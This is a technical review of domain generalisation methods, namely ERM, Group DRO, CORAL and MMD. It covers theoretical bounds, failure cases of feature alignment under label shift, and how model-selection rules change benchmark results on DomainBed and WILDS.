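Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the standard argument for making domains look alike. They take a classifier $h$ from some class $H$, such as all linear classifiers on a given set of features, and compare its error rate $\varepsilon_S(h)$ in a source domain with its error rate $\varepsilon_T(h)$ in a target domain. Leaving aside sampling error,

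$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda$$

The first term is the source error, which ordinary training reduces. The second is a divergence between the domains:

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_S[h\neq h']-\Pr_T[h\neq h']\big|$$

It measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can change from one domain to the other. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled data. The third term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')$ that any single classifier $h'$ in the class can achieve.

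To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. In the target domain, $h$ can only be wrong where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can only disagree where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound. For example, if $h$ has a source error of 5%, half the divergence is 0.04, and $h^*$ is wrong on 1% of source cases and 2% of target cases, then the target error of $h$ is at most 12%.

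CORAL and MMD are meant to reduce the second term, though they use other distances. The argument works if $\lambda$ is small and stays small. Ben-David and colleagues expect this in most adaptation problems, and note that if $\lambda$ is large, no classifier does well in both domains and training on the source can't be expected to work on the target.

In domain generalisation, the penalty acts only on the training sites. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) describes a bound for this case by Albuquerque and colleagues. The bound grows with the largest distance between two training domains and with the distance from the test domain to the set of mixtures of the training domains. Alignment reduces the first distance directly, but it reduces the second only if the new site's features happen to move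 along with those of the training sites.

The penalty may also increase the first term. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* addresses this concern with a method that reduces the penalty only as far as possible without raising the prediction loss above its minimum.

### How alignment can make the third term larger

The classifier works on features, so $\lambda$ depends on the featuriser. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment takes $\lambda$ from its best value to its worst. Each case has one measurement, $x$, spread evenly between −1 and 0 in the source domain and between 1 and 2 in the target. In both domains, a case is positive if $x$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. A classifier using this rule makes no errors, so $\lambda=0$ before alignment.

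Now suppose the featuriser adds 1 to every source value and subtracts 1 from every target value. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between their distributions is zero. But the positive cases are in the upper half of the range in the source and in the lower half in the target, so any prediction a classifier makes from a feature value is right in one domain and wrong in the other.

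| | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Source values | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Target values | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Positive source cases | above −0.5 | above 0.5 |
| Positive target cases | below 1.5 | below 0.5 |
| Lowest possible sum of the two error rates | 0 | 1 |

A classifier that is perfect in the source domain is now wrong about every target case. The original problem was covariate shift, since a single rule gave the right label everywhere. Alignment turned it into concept shift in the features. The relation between features and labels therefore has to be stable, as well as the relation between inputs and labels.

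In domain generalisation, the prediction loss prevents the featuriser from reversing the diagnosis at one of two training hospitals, because both have labels and the reversal would cause many errors. The loss gives no such protection at the new hospital. *Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021) warns against treating $\lambda$ as a constant and derives a bound whose corresponding term doesn't depend on the featuriser. This makes the theory cleaner, but the term still involves the unseen domain, so nobody can calculate it during training.

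### When one site has more positive cases

A second objection applies even when the featuriser is not contrived. Suppose 90% of cases are positive at hospital A and 50% at hospital B, and alignment has made the two hospitals' feature distributions identical. Any classifier on those features must then predict "positive" at the same rate $r$ at both hospitals.

If a hospital's true positive rate is $p$, the classifier's error rate there is at least $|p-r|$, because false positives and false negatives can cancel in the total number of positive predictions but both count as errors. The two error rates therefore satisfy

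$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ \ge\ |0.9-r|+|0.5-r|\ \ge\ 0.4$$

With $r=0.9$, the classifier could be perfect at A but would be wrong at least 40% of the time at B. With $r=0.7$, it would be wrong at least 20% of the time at both. More data or a larger network would not lower these minimum error rates.

Partial alignment weakens the limit. Let $\tau$ be the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The rates of positive predictions can then differ by up to $\tau$, so the error rates sum to at least $0.4-\tau$. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar trade-off using the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$:

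$$\varepsilon_A+\varepsilon_B\ \ge\ \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(\text{labels})-d_{JS}(\text{features})\Big)^2$$

For 90% and 50% with perfect alignment this gives only about 0.07, so simple counting gives a much stronger limit here.

The argument assumes that whole distributions match, as they do when MMD with a characteristic kernel reaches zero. CORAL matches only means and covariances, but this can be just as harmful. Suppose tumour patches look the same at both hospitals and so do healthy patches, so that only the proportions differ. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average features of the two classes, the hospitals' means differ by

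$$(0.9-0.5)(\mu_+-\mu_-)=0.4\,(\mu_+-\mu_-)$$

The penalty on means can therefore reach zero only if tumour and healthy patches have the same average features, but matching these averages removes much of the information a linear classifier uses to tell them apart.

If the network can tell the hospitals apart, it can still satisfy CORAL without losing accuracy. A featuriser could give tumour patches a value of 1/3 and healthy patches −3 at A, and use 1 and −1 at B. Both hospitals then have mean 0 and variance 1, and a threshold at 0 classifies every patch correctly. But this relies on recognising A and B, so it is unlikely to work at a third hospital.

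Zhao and colleagues also ran experiments on three datasets of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. They used DANN, which aligns features by training them to fool a second network that is trained to identify the domain. Across four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. The pattern was similar on datasets they had artificially unbalanced. The experiments didn't include CORAL or MMD, but the same limit applies to any method that makes feature distributions match.

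### Aligning within each class

The natural response is to align each class separately, matching tumour patches with tumour patches and healthy patches with healthy ones. The overall feature distributions can then still differ between domains to reflect different class proportions. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives this approach a theoretical basis. The theory assumes generalised label shift, which means that some features have the same distribution for a given label in every domain, however common the label is.

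Class-wise alignment needs labels in every domain it aligns. The training sites have labels in domain generalisation, but the target has none in unsupervised adaptation, so the developer has to estimate its labels or class proportions. Class-wise alignment also needs enough examples of each class. If a class makes up 10% of a hospital's data, a batch with eight examples from that hospital contains none of that class 43% of the time.

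The class proportions at the new site still matter even if the alignment is perfect. A patch whose features are equally typical of tumour and healthy tissue has a 90% chance of being a tumour at hospital A and a 50% chance at B, so the best decision threshold differs between them. This matters little if the classes are well separated, but it can matter a lot for hard cases.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, put both kinds of difference into one bound. They hold out training domain $i$ and compare the loss there, $R_i$, with the loss on the other training domains, $R_{-i}$:

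$$R_i\le R_{-i}+\sum_c|\pi_i(c)-\pi_{-i}(c)|\,R_{-i,c}+L\sum_c\pi_i(c)\,W_1(P_{i,c},P_{-i,c})$$

Here $\pi(c)$ is the share of class $c$, $R_{-i,c}$ is the loss on that class in the other domains, and $P_{i,c}$ is the distribution of its features. $W_1$ measures how far the features of one domain would have to move to match those of the other, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change as features move.

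The first sum is the added loss from label shift, and it is small if the model predicts every class well. Suppose 50% of patches show tumour in the other hospitals and 90% do in the held-out one. If the model's loss is 0.05 on tumour patches and 0.20 on healthy ones, the added loss is at most $0.4\times0.05+0.4\times0.20=0.10$. If both losses were 0.01, it would be at most 0.008. So when classes are easy to recognise, label shift does little harm to an ordinary model, but a penalty that matches overall feature distributions can still do a lot of harm.

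### What Group DRO guarantees at a new site

Group DRO limits the loss on every mixture of the training domains, but not on other distributions. If one hospital's slides are pink and another's are purple, a mixture contains some pink slides and some purple ones. A hospital whose slides are all a colour in between is not a mixture of the two, so Group DRO does not limit the loss there.

Yeom and colleagues also have a bound that shows how far the guarantee extends to a new domain $T$. For any mixture weights $\pi_d$,

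$$R_T\le\sum_d\pi_dR_d+L\,W_1\Big(T,\sum_d\pi_dP_d\Big)$$

The first term of the bound can't exceed the loss on the worst training site, which Group DRO minimises. The second depends on how far the new site is from a mixture of the training sites, and Group DRO is not designed to reduce it. If the worst training loss is 0.3 and the second term is 0.1, the loss at the new site is at most 0.4. If the new site has an unfamiliar scanner and the second term is 2, the bound rises to 2.3, which is too high to be useful.

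Group DRO can therefore help at an unseen site that resembles a training site where ERM has a high loss. Suppose most training patches come from large hospitals with new scanners and a few come from a small clinic with an old one. ERM has a loss of 0.2 on the hospitals' patches and 0.9 on the clinic's, while Group DRO has a loss of 0.3 on both. If 80% of a new site's patches are like the clinic's and the rest are like the hospitals', its loss is 0.76 with ERM and 0.3 with Group DRO. ERM has the lower loss if fewer than about one in seven of the new site's patches are like the clinic's.

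This benefit disappears if the worst training domain is merely noisy. In the earlier example of two hospitals, one with unreliable labels, Group DRO selected a model with losses of 0.50 at the noisy hospital and 0.40 at the clean one over a model with losses of 0.53 and 0.05. If one new hospital in ten resembles the noisy one and the rest resemble the clean one, the average loss at new hospitals is 0.41 with the first model and 0.10 with the second. Group DRO's choice slightly reduces the loss at noisy hospitals, where no model can do well, but greatly increases it at the others.

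Krueger and colleagues proposed a way to extend the guarantee beyond mixtures, by allowing the weights of the domains to go slightly below zero as long as they still add up to one. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with $m$ domains and a lowest weight of $-\alpha$, this amounts to minimising

$$(1+m\alpha)\max_dR_d-\alpha\sum_dR_d$$

For three hospitals with losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 and $\alpha=0.1$, the objective's value is 1.02. If the middle loss falls to 0.2, the value rises to 1.04, because the objective also penalises differences between hospitals. The objective protects against shifts that exaggerate the known differences. The guarantee still does not cover a new scanner whose effects are unlike any of these differences.

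### When ordinary training is already the best choice

A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a better worst case. If an opponent chooses a single test domain from the mixtures of the training domains, the Group DRO solution is minimax optimal by definition. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this criterion too conservative for most uses, since in practice no opponent picks the next hospital to cause the greatest possible harm.

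One analysis treats training as a repeated game. In each round, a new mixture of domains arrives, the model incurs a loss on it, and the developer retrains with the new data included. Regret is the model's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. If the losses are strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount), the regret of ERM after $t$ rounds grows no faster than $\log t$, and no method can improve on that rate. The regret added by each round shrinks as $1/t$, so the fiftieth round adds about a tenth as much as the fifth.

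If weights can be negative, no method can guarantee that average regret falls to zero against an opponent who reacts to each model. If the opponent has to fix the sequence in advance, the best possible growth rate for total regret is $\sqrt t$, and a version of ERM with added noise achieves it, though the computation may be infeasible. These results apply to developers who keep retraining and can tolerate a bad result at one site, but not to a hospital that will install a model once and cannot tolerate a failure.

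Other theory assumes that sites are random draws from some population of sites and asks about average performance at the next one. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, show that for losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss at a new site exceeds the training loss by at most two terms for the model's complexity plus

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

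with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $m$ is the number of training sites and $n$ is the number of examples from each. More examples per site reduce only the first term. At 95% confidence, the second is about 0.28 for 243 wildlife cameras. For three hospitals it is about 2.6, which is no guarantee at all, because the loss can't exceed 1.

Wang, Wu and Zhang show in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that, in the hardest cases, the excess error of any method shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt m$, even with unlimited data from every site. Li and colleagues' result for ERM has the same dependence on $m$ for typical classes of models, so another method could improve the constant but not the rate. In *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, a revised version of Li and colleagues' paper, Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues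 (2022) compare upper bounds for ERM with lower bounds for all methods. They conclude that no method can significantly outperform ERM in any of the settings they study. One of these settings limits the distances between domains, so other methods have no large advantage in the worst case even when the domains are known to be fairly similar.

Wang, Wu and Zhang also tested how much the number of domains matters. They used images of digits in two colours, where the strength of the link between colour and label varies by domain. In the test domain, colour is unrelated to the label. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so the best possible accuracy is 75%.

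| Training domains | ERM (%) | Group DRO (%) | CORAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0 | 67.1 | 65.9 |
| 10 | 72.3 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| 48 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.4 |

Going from 4 to 192 domains raised every method's score by more than seven points, while choosing between these methods never changed it by much more than one point. The task is artificial and favours ERM, because the domains' colour links are drawn evenly from both directions and nearly cancel in the pooled data when there are many domains.

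That cancellation is close to the condition for another optimality result, in *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* by Wang, Saxon and colleagues (2022). They assume that an image depends on its label and on a nuisance factor such as colour or background, and that only the link between label and nuisance varies between domains. If the domains differ enough that relying on the nuisance is worse than guessing in at least one of them, the minimax optimal classifier is the best one for balanced data, in which label and nuisance are independent. ERM is then optimal if the pooled data are balanced. The data are unbalanced if, for example, most tumour patches come from the hospital with the darkest stain, and ERM may then learn to treat dark stain as a sign of cancer. The paper's remedy is to train as usual on balanced batches, which resembles the group balancing that did so well against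 Group DRO.

### Which shifts occur in practice

The relation between input and label often changes in tabular data about people and traffic. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built the WhyShift benchmark from five such datasets and compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. They used Cai and colleagues' decomposition to divide each drop in accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in the relation. The changed relation accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points.

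| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to a changed input–label relation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

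The change from 2010 to 2017 was the only one of these six shifts in which changes in the inputs mattered more than changes in the relation between inputs and outcome. One comparison over time is too few to generalise from, but it shows that a shift over time need not be mainly a change in that relation.

Changes in the relation also made accuracy at the source a poor guide to accuracy at the target. The squared correlation between the two, across methods and settings, was 0.19 for income in California and Puerto Rico, compared with 0.84 for an artificial shift from younger to older Californians in which only the inputs changed much. The results of distributionally robust methods varied greatly with their settings. Because each model was trained on a single source, the study is stronger evidence about the shifts than about methods that need several training domains.

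Liu and colleagues expect fewer such changes in images and text, which makes alignment better suited to medical and wildlife images than to census tables. It suits those images only if each class is about as common at one site as at another, which is often untrue of species or diseases.

If the relation does change, a single model can't be right everywhere. Suppose a metal roof indicates a wealthier household 80% of the time in one country and 30% of the time in another. A model given only the roof type has error rates on metal-roofed households that sum to at least 0.9 over the two countries. A model also given the country can reduce the sum to 0.5. Matching features or reweighting countries doesn't help, because neither gives the model the country as an input.

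### Recent proposals that relax the assumptions

One response is to give the model information about the domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) shows that the key case in which this can strictly improve on pooled ERM is when the relation between inputs and labels changes across domains. It proposes a form of ERM that takes domain information as an extra input. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this improved accuracy by 0 to 1.6 points with six pre-trained networks. A small gain is unsurprising, since a dog has the same label in a photograph and a sketch. At test time, the method needs a description of the new domain or, failing that, unlabelled data from it.

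Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), keep one featuriser but train a separate classifier, or expert, for each domain. If $R_{i,j}$ is the loss of expert $i$ on data from domain $j$, they minimise

$$\sum_iR_{i,i}+\gamma\max_{i,j}R_{i,j}$$

The first part makes each expert good at its own domain, and the second limits how badly it does on data from other domains. At test time, the model averages the experts' outputs.

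| Task and measure | ERM | CORAL | MMD | Group DRO | Multi-expert DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight subpopulation-shift datasets, mean worst-group accuracy (%) | 57.6 | – | 54.4 | 67.4 | 69.5 |
| Tumour detection, accuracy (%) | 70.8, or 84.2 pre-trained | 59.5 | – | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Wildlife cameras, macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | – | 23.9 | 31.5 |
| Wealth from satellite images, worst-group correlation | 0.45 | 0.44 | – | 0.39 | 0.49 |

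On the eight subpopulation datasets, Group DRO with several classifiers but its usual objective reached 67.8%, so most of the gain comes from the new objective. But fixed group weights reached 68.7%, only 0.8 points below multi-expert DRO. For tumour detection, multi-expert DRO's lead falls from 17.0 points to 3.6 when the comparison is with ERM that starts from pre-trained weights, which is the safer comparison. On wildlife cameras, multi-expert DRO is well ahead of Group DRO but about level with ERM.

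MMD's low average is mostly due to CelebA, where its worst-group accuracy was 24.4%, compared with 62.6% for ERM. Label shift is a plausible reason, because blond hair is much rarer among the men in CelebA than among the women.

Jeong and colleagues' method uses $m^2$ losses, all from the training domains. Because Group DRO uses only $m$, they describe their method as covering a larger set of shifts. With the usual cross-entropy loss, however, averaging the experts' outputs gives a loss on each training domain no higher than the experts' average loss there, so the model's guarantee still covers only mixtures of those domains. Any advantage at a hospital outside those mixtures must come from better features or from averaging several classifiers.

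Yeom and colleagues' method, RC-ALIGN, addresses label shift and changes within classes together. It pulls each example's features towards the average for the same class in other domains. It also repeatedly holds out one training domain, adapts the model on the others and tests it on the held-out domain. Yeom and colleagues compared RC-ALIGN with the three methods on four standard image datasets, and on five versions of such datasets in which some classes are rare and class frequencies differ between domains.

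| Mean accuracy (%) | ERM | Group DRO | MMD | CORAL | RC-ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard datasets | 68.9 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 70.3 | 73.0 |
| Five datasets with rare classes | 77.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 78.0 | 81.7 |

On VLCS, one of the standard datasets, adding only the class-wise alignment to ERM raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%, compared with 78.8% for CORAL. The full method reached 81.0%, so a good part of its advantage comes from other components, one of which is a form of data augmentation. The best earlier method averaged 72.6% on the standard datasets, only 0.4 points below RC-ALIGN. On the datasets with rare classes, retraining just the classifier on class-balanced data, without any alignment, averaged 79.2%, which is better than all three older methods.

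## How are the penalties, step sizes and stopping points chosen?

Training sets a network's parameters, but the developer chooses its hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight. The developer also chooses which checkpoint, or copy of the network saved during training, to use. Researchers call these choices model selection. Developers usually try several settings and keep the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data of the kind the model will face. In domain generalisation there are no such data, so developers need another rule, and that rule can affect the score more than the choice between ERM, Group DRO, CORAL and MMD.

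### What there is to tune

All four methods have a learning rate, a batch size, a stopping point and a weight decay (the strength of the L2 penalty). CORAL and MMD each add a penalty weight, and MMD also adds one or more kernel bandwidths. Group DRO adds the step size $\eta_q$ for its group weights and the constant $C$ in the adjustment for group size. Weight decay and early stopping matter most for Group DRO, because its group weights have little effect once a network fits every training example.

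Sun and Saenko chose the penalty weight for Deep CORAL so that the classification loss and the CORAL loss were roughly equal at the end of training. This rule needs no labels from the target domain, but it takes a few trial runs because changing the weight changes both losses. Its main weakness is that equal losses have no direct connection with accuracy in a new domain. Implementations also scale the CORAL loss differently, so the same rule can produce strong alignment in one and weak alignment in another.

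Later comparisons mostly search a range of values instead. For DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain. These are their ranges for a ResNet50:

| Setting | Methods | Default | Search range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | All | 0.00005 | 0.00001 to 0.0003 |
| Batch size per domain | All | 32 | 8 to 45 |
| Dropout | All | 0 | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
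| Weight decay | All | 0 | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| Penalty weight | CORAL, MMD | 1 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Group step size | Group DRO | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 (code), 0.1 to 10 (printed table) |

The search samples every hyperparameter except dropout evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a penalty weight is as likely to fall between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10. Twenty trials are enough to find good settings if these are fairly common. If 10% of the search space works well, the chance of hitting it at least once is $1-0.9^{20}\approx88\%$, but if only 5% does, the chance falls to 64%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that running more than 20 trials didn't significantly improve their results.

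The two ranges for the group step size come from the same paper. In both the first version, from 2020, and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2021, a table gives 0.1 to 10 and a code listing gives 0.001 to 0.1. The code is almost certainly right, because the default of 0.01 lies outside the table's range and Zhang and Zhang's modified copy of the DomainBed software also has 0.001 to 0.1. DomainBed's documentation, as reproduced by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, refers readers to the code for the ranges.

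The difference matters to anyone who copies the values. Suppose the losses at two hospitals stay at 0.9 and 0.2. With a step size of 0.01, the worse hospital's weight takes about 99 updates to become twice the other's. With 0.1, it takes 10. With 10, the top of the printed range, the worse hospital has about 1,100 times the other's weight after one update, so training would jump between hospitals.

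DomainBed's search also leaves out some settings that matter for these methods. It keeps MMD's bandwidths fixed, and the Group DRO code in the paper has no adjustment for group size. The search tries weight decay only up to 0.01, whereas Sagawa and colleagues needed 0.1 on CelebA and 1.0 on Waterbirds for Group DRO to work well. These values aren't strictly comparable, because DomainBed uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients. Still, DomainBed probably tests Group DRO with weaker regularisation than Sagawa and colleagues recommend, and relies on early stopping to compensate.

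For the tumour data in WILDS, Koh and colleagues used a small grid instead of random draws. They tried learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 with weight decays of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and chose a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. They trained for five passes through the data and kept the best checkpoint. For CORAL, they chose a penalty weight of 0.1. Because that was the lowest value in the grid, an even weaker penalty, or perhaps none, might have worked better.

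### Three rules for choosing

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz select models in DomainBed in three ways. For all three, they split each domain's data 80/20, use the larger parts for training and final testing, and use the smaller parts for selection.

*Training-domain validation* keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the smaller parts of the training domains. It requires training only one model per setting, and it can also choose the checkpoint. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains, which can fail, as in Colored MNIST, a DomainBed dataset of red and blue digits. Colour predicts the label about 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in another, but predicts the wrong label 90% of the time in the third. The shape of the digit predicts the label only 75% of the time, so a network that relies on colour gets the highest validation accuracy in the first two domains. With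 the third as the test domain, ERM scored 10.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

The paper describes this rule as pooling the validation examples, but the code in Zhang and Zhang's copy averages the domains' accuracies. The two methods can select different models when domains differ in size. Suppose a large hospital supplies 900 validation patches and a small one supplies 100. Model A is right on 90% of the large hospital's patches and 50% of the small one's, and model B is right on 84% and 70%. Model A has the higher pooled accuracy, 86.0% to 82.6%, but model B has the higher average, 77% to 70%. Averaging makes more sense if the next hospital is as likely to resemble the small one as the large one.

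*Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains one model for each training domain, leaving that domain out and testing on it. The developer picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains and uses them to train on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains are drawn from the same population of domains. It imitates the real task more closely than the first rule, but with three training domains, each setting requires four models instead of one. Each model it evaluates is also trained on only two of the three domains, so the settings that suit it may not suit the final model. On Colored MNIST, it would also miss the reliance on colour if colour predicts the label in the same way in both training domains.

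*Oracle selection* uses labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow only one evaluation per combination of settings, at the final checkpoint, so it can't choose a stopping point. They include it to show how good the trained models are when selection isn't a problem, but don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. They also argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete, since any such rule relies on an assumption about the test domain.

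### What DomainBed found

DomainBed dates from 2020, and its ResNet50 networks are small by current standards, but it is still the main reference for these comparisons because it tuned every method in the same way. The first version covers nine methods and 45,900 trained networks, and the ICLR version covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks. Their results differ, and this report gives the ICLR numbers unless stated otherwise. In both versions, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each domain in turn as the test domain and repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits.

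| Accuracy (%), training-domain validation | Domains | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 colour patterns | 51.5 | 52.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 77.5 | 76.7 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| PACS | 4 artistic styles | 85.5 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| Office-Home | 4 image styles | 66.5 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
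| Terra Incognita | 4 wildlife cameras | 46.1 | 43.2 | 47.6 | 42.2 |
| DomainNet | 6 image styles | 40.9 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 23.4 |
| Average | | 66.6 | 64.8 | 67.5 | 63.3 |

CORAL had the highest average of all fourteen methods, 0.9 points above ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, although in their own results CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM and recommended either ERM or CORAL. CORAL's most convincing gain was on Office-Home, where it led ERM by 2.2 points and both methods had standard errors of 0.3.

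On average, Group DRO trailed ERM by 1.8 points and MMD trailed it by 3.3. DomainNet accounts for 1.1 and 2.5 of those points, respectively. MMD's DomainNet score has a standard error of 9.5 points over three repetitions, so at least one repetition probably failed. In the first version, MMD scored 39.4% on DomainNet and averaged 66.8%, against 67.0% for ERM. The ICLR average therefore understates MMD's usual performance.

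ERM did well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a good network and tuned it carefully. ERM averaged 81.9% over four datasets, slightly above the 81.6% average of the best previously published results on each. Some of those earlier results came from the smaller ResNet18. Replacing ResNet18 with ResNet50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM.

### How the rule changes the result on wildlife cameras

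Terra Incognita is the only DomainBed dataset whose domains are geographic sites. It has 24,788 photographs of wild animals in ten classes, taken at four camera locations. Each model trains on three locations and is tested on the fourth. The figures in brackets are standard errors.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 46.1 (1.8) | 43.2 (1.1) | 47.6 (1.0) | 42.2 (1.6) |
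| Leave-one-domain-out | 41.4 (1.4) | 44.9 (1.4) | 46.3 (1.7) | 46.5 (1.5) |
| Oracle | 53.0 (0.3) | 52.4 (0.1) | 52.8 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.4) |

With oracle selection, the four methods score within one point of each other. ERM's score varies by 11.6 points across selection rules. MMD ranks last with training-domain validation and first with leave-one-domain-out validation.

So the trained networks often include some that do fairly well at the new camera, but neither of the realistic rules reliably finds them. For ERM, the oracle beats training-domain validation by 6.9 points on Terra Incognita, but by at most 1.2 points on the other four datasets of real images. Selection therefore seems to matter most for the dataset closest to a real spatial shift, though one dataset with four cameras is weak evidence.

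In the first version, ERM scored 47.2% with training-domain validation, 46.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 52.7% with the oracle. The oracle scores agree closely between versions, but ERM's leave-one-domain-out score differs by 4.8 points. Comparisons between methods are also unstable. With training-domain validation, MMD was 2.1 points ahead of ERM in the first version and 3.9 points behind in the second. The first version also lists scores for each camera. At location L100, selecting from the same pool of trained networks gave Group DRO a score of 31.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation, 47.2% with training-domain validation and 61.2% with the oracle.

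A fair comparison must use the same selection rule for every method. In these results, MMD scores 52.0% with the oracle, and ERM scores 46.1% with training-domain validation. Comparing these two numbers would give MMD a 5.9-point advantage, but ERM scores a point higher than MMD when both use the oracle.

### Validation on further unseen sites

WILDS sets aside validation domains outside the training and test sets. These are additional cameras for the wildlife images and, for tumour detection, the remaining one of the five hospitals, which supplies 34,904 patches. Koh and colleagues use these domains to choose both the hyperparameters and the checkpoint. This also helps ERM, so even its results depend slightly on domain labels.

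Unlike leave-one-domain-out validation, this approach evaluates the model that the developer will use, and it requires training only one model per setting. However, the validation domains contribute nothing to training. This matters little when there are more than 200 training cameras, but when there are only four cameras and three are available for training, setting one aside removes a third of the training cameras.

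Koh and colleagues found that validation on unseen domains gave test results at least as good as validation on held-out data from the training domains. In DomainBed, however, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that training-domain validation beat leave-one-domain-out validation for most methods. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. DomainBed's datasets have few domains, and these can be as different as cartoons and photographs, so accuracy on one unseen domain may not predict accuracy on another well. DomainBed's leave-one-domain-out procedure also retrains the model after selection, which Koh and colleagues' procedure does not.

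Validation data from a single unseen hospital can still be misleading. The table shows tumour detection accuracy over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Accuracy (%) | Training hospitals, held-out patches | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

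CORAL scores highest of the three on both kinds of validation data but lowest, by a wide margin, at the test hospital. A developer who followed the validation results would have chosen it. The ten runs of each method differed only in their random seeds, yet test accuracy varied much more than validation accuracy. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to early stopping, which selects the point where each run scores best at the validation hospital and so makes the runs' scores there more similar. They conclude that some models do well at all the hospitals, but that the training and validation data aren't enough to identify them reliably.

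### Blocks of sites and the latest year

The right validation set depends on where and when people will use the model. If there are many sites, leaving out one at a time takes too much computation. With 243 cameras, it would mean training 243 extra models for every combination of settings. Dividing the cameras into five blocks of about 49 reduces this to five. All of a camera's images must be in the same block, or the model will be validated on backgrounds it was trained on.

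Random blocks are suitable if the new cameras will stand among the old ones. If the model is meant for another region, each block should be a region, so that the validation cameras are also far from the training cameras. Validation would be too easy if neighbouring cameras were in different blocks, as it is with random splits.

For shifts over time, the developer should validate on the latest part of the training period. In the land-use data, Koh and colleagues validate on 2013 to 2015, the years between the training and test periods. Holding out an early year would only test whether the model can fill a gap between years it has trained on. If a model will be in use for three years after its last training data, the validation data should be up to three years newer than the training data.

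One validation year can be as unrepresentative as one hospital. A developer with data up to 2020 could train on data up to 2017 and validate on 2018, then train up to 2018 and validate on 2019, and finally train up to 2019 and validate on 2020. The average over the three validation years is a better guide than the result for 2020 alone, but it requires training three models per setting.

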